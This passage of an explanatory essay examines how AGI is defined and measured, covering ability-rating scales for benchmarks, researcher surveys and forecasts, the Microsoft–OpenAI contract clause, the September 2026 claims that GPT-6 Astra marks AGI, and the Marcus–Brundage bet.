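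Zhou's group rated about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks and tested 15 language models on them. They plotted each model's success rate against the level of each demand. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds about half the time. Unlike g, this level doesn't depend on which other people or models took the tests, so it stays the same when better models arrive.

The ratings also showed that one benchmark, a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning, requires specialist knowledge and a sense of one's own limits as well. A model could improve its score by learning more facts.

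Zhou and colleagues then trained a simple program to predict, from a question's ratings alone, whether a particular model would answer it correctly. Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, put the accuracy at about 88 percent for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is hard to judge without a baseline, because if a model gets 75 percent of the questions right, a program that always predicts success will be right 75 percent of the time. A more informative result is that the ratings predicted results better than methods that work directly from a question's wording, with the greatest advantage on tasks and benchmarks new to the program. Predictions for unfamiliar benchmarks were still less accurate than those for familiar ones.

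One reason to want a definition of intelligence is to know whether a gain on one test should carry over to other work. Zhou's scales help with this. In the invented example, a laboratory's model went from 80 to 180 correct answers on a chemistry exam. The laboratory should expect the model to do better on legal puzzles and timetables as well if its level rose on the reasoning scales, but not if it rose only for knowledge of natural science. The laboratory could make this prediction without defining general intelligence and check it the next day.

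It would still rely on 18 smaller definitions. Each rubric states what counts as a higher level of some demand, and researchers with a different theory of the mind would write different rubrics. But they can test whose rubrics are better, because a set that leaves out an important demand will give worse predictions. Thomson and Joule improved thermometers in a similar way, by starting with an imperfect scale and using it to find its own errors.

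Zhou's group tested the scales on separate questions with checkable answers, which is an easier test than the one that matters most for AGI. GPT-6 Astra made a different kind of mistake in the pilot experiment. It solved many small problems along the way but failed to notice that its own settings had ruined the result. If ratings like these could predict which of Epoch AI's tasks the next model will pass, that would be much stronger evidence that they measure what such work demands.

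Even perfect predictions would not settle what counts as an AGI. Someone would still have to decide how high each of the 18 levels in a model's profile must be, and people who disagree about AGI will choose different minimums. The scales also do not explain intelligence in Deutsch's sense. They explain a failure by showing that a question demanded more ability than the model had, whereas Deutsch wants to know how that ability works.

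## Surveys, forecasts and claims that AGI has arrived

Researchers who forecast AGI, companies that write it into contracts and executives who announce its arrival find it harder to avoid the term than engineers do, because engineers can compare two models without agreeing on what AGI is. If the lack of a definition does measurable harm, that harm should show up in these forecasts, contracts and announcements.

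### Surveys of definitions

In 2017 Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis began asking people with an interest in AI to rate published definitions of human and machine intelligence. More than 500 people from over 50 countries replied. Among the definitions of machine intelligence, Wang's, about adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, got the most support. More than half of the respondents agreed with it, but a large minority did not. The respondents volunteered, so the survey can't show how common each view is in the field.

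In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading society of AI researchers, published a survey of 475 respondents as part of a report on the future of the field. About two-thirds of the respondents were from universities. Seventy-six percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. When they had to choose, 77 percent preferred to aim for systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23 percent preferred to pursue AGI directly.

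The 76 percent is hard to check against later events. A respondent who thinks AGI must be able to cook in a stranger's kitchen and one who thinks it only has to do office work could both have answered "unlikely". Progress since then might prove the second respondent wrong but not the first, yet the survey counted their answers as the same opinion. "Current approaches" is also vague, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a model that reasons at length counts as one.

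### Forecasts that depend on the wording

The research group AI Impacts defined its terms more carefully, but two similar questions in its survey, published in January 2024, still produced very different forecasts. It asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. As Aguilera Briones notes, the median date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

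An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later. AI Impacts had found similar gaps before:

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

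The two questions went to different people, so few if any respondents contradicted themselves. The answers may differ because "every occupation" makes people think of surgeons and plumbers, while "every task" makes them think of the short problems in benchmarks. Researchers also tend to give earlier dates when they have to name the year when the chance reaches 50 percent than when they have to estimate the chance for a given year.

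These dates are outdated because the researchers gave them before the first models that reason at length appeared. But the surveys still show how opinion changed. The wording for tasks stayed the same from 2022 to 2023 and the median date moved 13 years earlier, so researchers probably became more optimistic about AI's abilities. A reader who compared the 2022 date for tasks with the 2023 date for occupations would wrongly conclude that they had become much more pessimistic.

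Later forecasters have tried to replace the term "AGI" with a list of requirements. The forecasting site Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI. The easier one requires a single system that can do well on a mathematics exam, learn an old video game and pass a Turing test, among other things. The harder one also requires the system to assemble a model car from written instructions, for example. In 2025 forecasters expected a system to meet the easier requirements several years before the harder ones.

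The Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a panel of more than 300 experts in 2025 and asked them to compare three descriptions of the world in 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI does years of research in days or weeks, writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. On average, the experts expected 23 percent of the panel to say in 2030 that this description fitted best, and 28 percent to choose the "slow" one. By November 2026 mathematicians had seen part of the rapid description come true, as VentureBeat reported, and people can see this without deciding whether AGI has arrived.

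### The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

For several years, the arrival of AGI would have had legal consequences. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had arrived. An early date would have favoured OpenAI over Microsoft, because OpenAI could keep its later technology to itself.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a financial definition of AGI, under which OpenAI would reach AGI once it had developed systems that could generate about $100 billion in profit for its early investors.

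This definition is precise enough for accountants to apply, but it has little to do with intelligence. Saudi Aramco has made more than $100 billion in a single year by selling oil. Under this definition, a mediocre chatbot with enough advertising might eventually count as AGI, and a machine that could do everything a person can might never count if OpenAI gave it away.

OpenAI and Microsoft changed their terms in October 2025. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, OpenAI could no longer decide alone that it had reached AGI, and an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include those developed after AGI. Either company could pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The companies didn't publish a standard for the panel to apply, so experts like those who answered Monett and Lewis would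 have had to agree on one, with a great deal of money at stake.

Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, reports that the companies have since replaced the AGI trigger in their contract with a fixed term. A date is a much worse guide to what AI can do than a good definition of AGI would be, but both companies can easily agree on whether it has passed.

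The contract is the clearest case in which the lack of a definition did harm, because two companies had to renegotiate rights that depended on a word they couldn't agree on how to define. The disagreement didn't stop either company from building better models. Aguilera Briones similarly argues that contracts and regulations that take effect when AGI arrives need a definition first, but that research on how AI systems behave and what risks they pose can continue without one.

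### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back on the model as the arrival of AGI, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

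Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to another reporter's account that Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. When someone at the briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". His announcement therefore had no legal effect, which may have made it easier to make.

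He had been equally vague before the launch. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would "cross most people's AGI threshold". Earlier in the interview he praised Turing for replacing an undefined question about intelligence with a test that anyone could run, but he did not propose a test for Astra.

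OpenAI has not used a single definition either. Its charter refers to most economically valuable work, but The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gives the company's definition as systems generally smarter than humans. A machine could be smarter than any person at desk work and still be unable to nurse, build or farm, which are a large part of the economy.

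OpenAI also had a test that fits its charter's definition of AGI. GDPval, which it introduced in 2025, has professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's on more than a thousand work tasks from 44 occupations. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that the launch materials didn't include GDPval. A good score wouldn't have proved that Astra was AGI, because GDPval leaves out physical work and long projects, but it would have been more relevant to the charter's definition than most of the results OpenAI published.

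Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". He had said so once before in 2026, as TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted, and that time he cited the popularity of AI agents. Between the two claims, he played down the question, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter*. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every company that wants to build AGI, so he has a financial interest in people believing it is here.

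Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the claims made for language models, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He also called the post an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

Investors took little notice. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that economists would expect real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, to show whether people believe AI is about to cause explosive growth. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. Interest rates are useful here because they don't depend on anyone's definition of AGI, but they only test belief in explosive growth. An investor could accept that Astra is AGI and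 still expect the economy to grow at its usual speed.

### What the critics disagreed about

Some of the dispute was about facts. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported in October that independent researchers thought Astra's record scores relied heavily on optimised prompts. Evaluators can check this by running the model with plainer prompts on problems it hasn't seen. Marcus (2026) raised a similar question on the day of the launch in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He welcomed evidence that the model builds symbolic models of unfamiliar games, an ability he had long said AI needed, but said the key question was how robust this ability is. He expected the model to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

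Other critics relied on different definitions. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such failures would matter a lot under Chollet's standard but hardly at all under OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by economically valuable work. In the same article, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney judged the claim by OpenAI's own definitions and found serious flaws in it. Her objection to Brockman is better because he can't answer that she is using the wrong standard.

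Musser asked three people who have thought about AGI for years, and they also disagreed. Agüera y Arcas had announced in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig that AGI had arrived. He thinks language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it can go on to do an open-ended range of other things. In people, language is a separate faculty, and some patients who lose it after brain damage can still play chess or do mathematics. But he finds no clean separation between language and other abilities in language models.

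Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks today's models do not deserve the "G" in AGI. In his view, a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less and would still learn and reason better. Goertzel found that Astra worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and he thought it lacked a creative spark.

Agüera y Arcas, Bach and Goertzel could agree about everything that Astra does and still reach these verdicts, because they use different criteria. Agüera y Arcas looks at the range of tasks a system can do, Bach at how efficiently it learns, and Goertzel at its originality. Agüera y Arcas is already persuaded. A better model might also persuade Goertzel, but it would not persuade Bach if it needed even more data.

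Huxiu argues that the disagreement shows AGI has not arrived, because the arguments would stop if a machine had crossed the threshold. It notes that three OpenAI executives gave three different answers about how close the company was. But people who use different standards can disagree about a machine that meets most of them. The dispute is good evidence that Astra does not satisfy every common definition of AGI, but it is not evidence that Astra fails them all.

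### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which grew out of the research community that popularised the term, compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the years. In AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), it noted that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It added that no generally accepted test exists. Among the older proposals it lists are these:

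| Test | What the machine has to do |
|---|---|
| Imitation game | Converse so well that a judge can't tell it from a person |
| Lovelace test | Create something that its designers can't account for by its design |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
| Robot student test | Take university courses and earn a degree |
| Employment test | Do the jobs that people are paid to do |
| Piaget-MacGyver room | Solve problems with whatever objects are in a room |

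For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, the AGI Society's table cites only evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace test has also become easier to pass than its inventors probably intended. When they proposed it in 2001, a programmer could usually explain a program's output from its rules, but the designers of a large neural network can't fully explain even a short poem it writes. The coffee test requires a body, so Astra could take it only as part of a robot.

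Astra's scores on newer tests vary widely. It scored close to 100 percent on the hardest FrontierMath problems, and on ARC-AGI-3 when it had the adapter. But it got 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench.

Huxiu also reports that Astra can complete tasks that take a person about 12 hours if a 50 percent success rate is good enough, but only tasks that take about 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80 percent of the time. A definition of AGI that mentions work but not reliability could therefore either include or exclude Astra, depending on the success rate required. Huxiu also describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave carelessly and lost $62,000 in four months.

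The AGI Society also warned against adding up what different systems can do. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem a few days after the claims about AGI, but a stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The Society's advice is sound, though citing earlier GPT models for the imitation game goes slightly against it. A newer model usually keeps its predecessor's abilities, but training can make it worse at some things, such as pretending to be human.

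### Ten tasks agreed in advance

One of the tests on the AGI Society's list came from two people who disagreed. On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out ten tasks:

1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh and explain the characters' motives.
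2. Do the same for a new novel, going beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who is not an expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, with little or no human help.
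9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, with little or no human help.
10. Convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage wins his bet with Marcus if AI can do eight of these tasks by the end of 2027, which both men agreed would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus would then give $2,000 to charity; otherwise, Brundage would give $20,000. Brundage therefore needs about a 91 percent chance of winning to break even on average. At one point, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17 percent chance.

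Marcus and Brundage addressed in advance several questions that people were still arguing about in September 2026. Ten completely separate systems don't count, but some tailoring is allowed. Each task should take only modest resources, for example a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel that both accept will decide the outcome and can take months to do so. The two men left out tasks that need a body because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

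The pass mark is so high that almost no human could meet it. Marcus and Brundage expect ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks, but say that two need an expert and four push the limits of the most proficient people. A system that did all six of the easier tasks would still need two of the hardest four. After a mathematician raised concerns about the tenth task, Marcus and Brundage proposed testing 20 papers and requiring success on all of them. A system that converts each paper correctly 95 percent of the time would have only a 36 percent chance of passing that test.

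Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus helped write the definition based on human cognitive tests that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025, but then answered Huang by pointing to the ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The tasks are older than that definition, so Marcus did not invent them to answer Huang. But Forrester is right that a machine could fail them and still have general intelligence, so failing is weak evidence against AGI, even though passing would be strong evidence for it.

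*2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes him as writing, on the day of Astra's launch, that as far as he knew no AI had done any of them. That claim is now open to some doubt. Astra learned the small games of ARC-AGI-3 quickly, though the bet covers almost any video game. Mathematicians and AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of famous conjectures that November, and the judges may have to decide whether a mathematical result counts as a scientific discovery and how much human help counts as "little".

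So even a careful list leaves room for judgement, but much less than the word "AGI" does. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt made a narrower bet on whether AI could write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that he has conceded. He and his opponent could settle the bet without defining intelligence, because they only had to agree on what a very good paper is, which mathematicians decide all the time.

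### Levels of AGI

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, has warned that the easiest way to reach AGI is to redefine it. A company can announce success by choosing a lower standard, as the history of ever narrower definitions suggests. Critics can also raise the standard whenever a machine gets close to meeting it. A good remedy should make both kinds of change harder.

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed in 2023 to replace the single threshold with levels:

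| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | Better than 90 percent of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | Better than 99 percent of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Levels of AGI" rates narrow and general systems separately. For example, it rates AlphaGo as a "virtuoso" narrow system and places the chatbots of 2023 at the first level of general AI. It suggests that "competent" general AI would match what many people had meant by AGI.

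This scheme settles some disputes. Agüera y Arcas could say that the chatbots of 2023 were general, people who require human-level skill could say that they were not yet competent, and both would be right. Forrester's verdict that AGI has arrived but is "just barely competent" is also easier to discuss than Huang's three-word claim.

But a general system reaches a level by performing at that level on most of a wide range of tasks, and Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks. Suppose an examiner uses 100 tasks and takes "most" to mean more than half. A model that is better than 95 percent of skilled adults at 45 tasks and better than 40 percent of them at the other 55 is below the competent level. A small improvement on six of the weaker tasks would make it competent. If the examiner then added ten tasks that the model does badly, the unchanged model would be below that level again. The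 levels replace one disputed threshold with five, but a claim that a system has reached a particular level is more specific than "AGI has arrived" and easier to refute.

### Fixing, replacing or dropping the term

Aguilera Briones wants people to settle the criterion before they judge a claim, and to ask who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it and who may change the rules. People would be right to be suspicious of a safety standard written by the company it regulates, even if the standard were technically sound.

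Brockman's claim does badly on these questions because OpenAI wrote its own definitions, benefits from meeting them, announced the result through its president and can revise them at will. The bet does much better. Marcus had proposed the tasks in earlier essays, but Brundage, who expected the opposite outcome, agreed to them. Outsiders will judge the results, and changes to the tasks are on the public record.

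However, the $100 billion profit threshold would also have passed much of this examination. Two companies with opposing interests agreed on it in advance, and accountants could have checked whether it had been met. A criterion can be clear, fixed and acceptable to both sides and still measure the wrong thing. Aguilera Briones's procedure protects against changing the rules after seeing the result, but it doesn't ensure that the rules are sensible.

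Ng's own proposal, from early 2026, is a test meant to stop companies from training for specific tasks. A judge designs several days of work that developers don't know about beforehand, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls. The machine uses an ordinary computer with internet access, and passes if it does the work as well as a skilled professional. Some judges might choose harder jobs than others, so many of them would have to run the test before a pass meant much.

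*AI Must Embrace Specialization*, a February 2026 paper co-written by LeCun, proposes to replace AGI with the goal of building machines that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also fill in where people have no ability at all. It argues that people aren't really general either, since evolution shaped them for a limited set of problems. Under the new goal, a machine would need to adapt quickly but wouldn't need every skill in advance.

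This goal suits a world in which companies build many specialised systems, and researchers would not have to argue about whether a machine lacks some human skill that nobody needs. But it has familiar problems. If one system learns radiology in two days and contract law in twenty, and another does the opposite, anyone who calls one of them more adaptable has to decide which subject matters more. There is also no agreed meaning of "important". And a system that has already read every law textbook will seem to learn law very fast, a problem Chollet dealt with by including prior knowledge and experience in his formula.

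Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues go further in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), asking the field to give up AGI as its overall aim. They describe six traps, including an illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word assume they want the same thing. Another is what they call generality debt, in which researchers who promise a system for everything can put off deciding what it is for, whom it should serve and how to test it. The paper recommends pursuing a variety of specific goals and giving people outside the field a larger role in choosing them.

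The survey of 475 researchers suggests that many would be willing to work toward specific goals, since most did not want to pursue AGI directly. Specific goals are also easier to check. A hospital that wants to miss fewer cancers can count the ones it misses, and it doesn't matter to the patients whether the system it uses is general.

The push to build one system for many tasks came largely from laboratories that had AGI as their goal, and the field might have been slower to try this if everybody had been required to state a specific goal. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as the goal of the whole field, so their argument is compatible with a few laboratories pursuing a vague ambition. Those laboratories would still have to say which abilities they had improved when they reported progress to everyone else.
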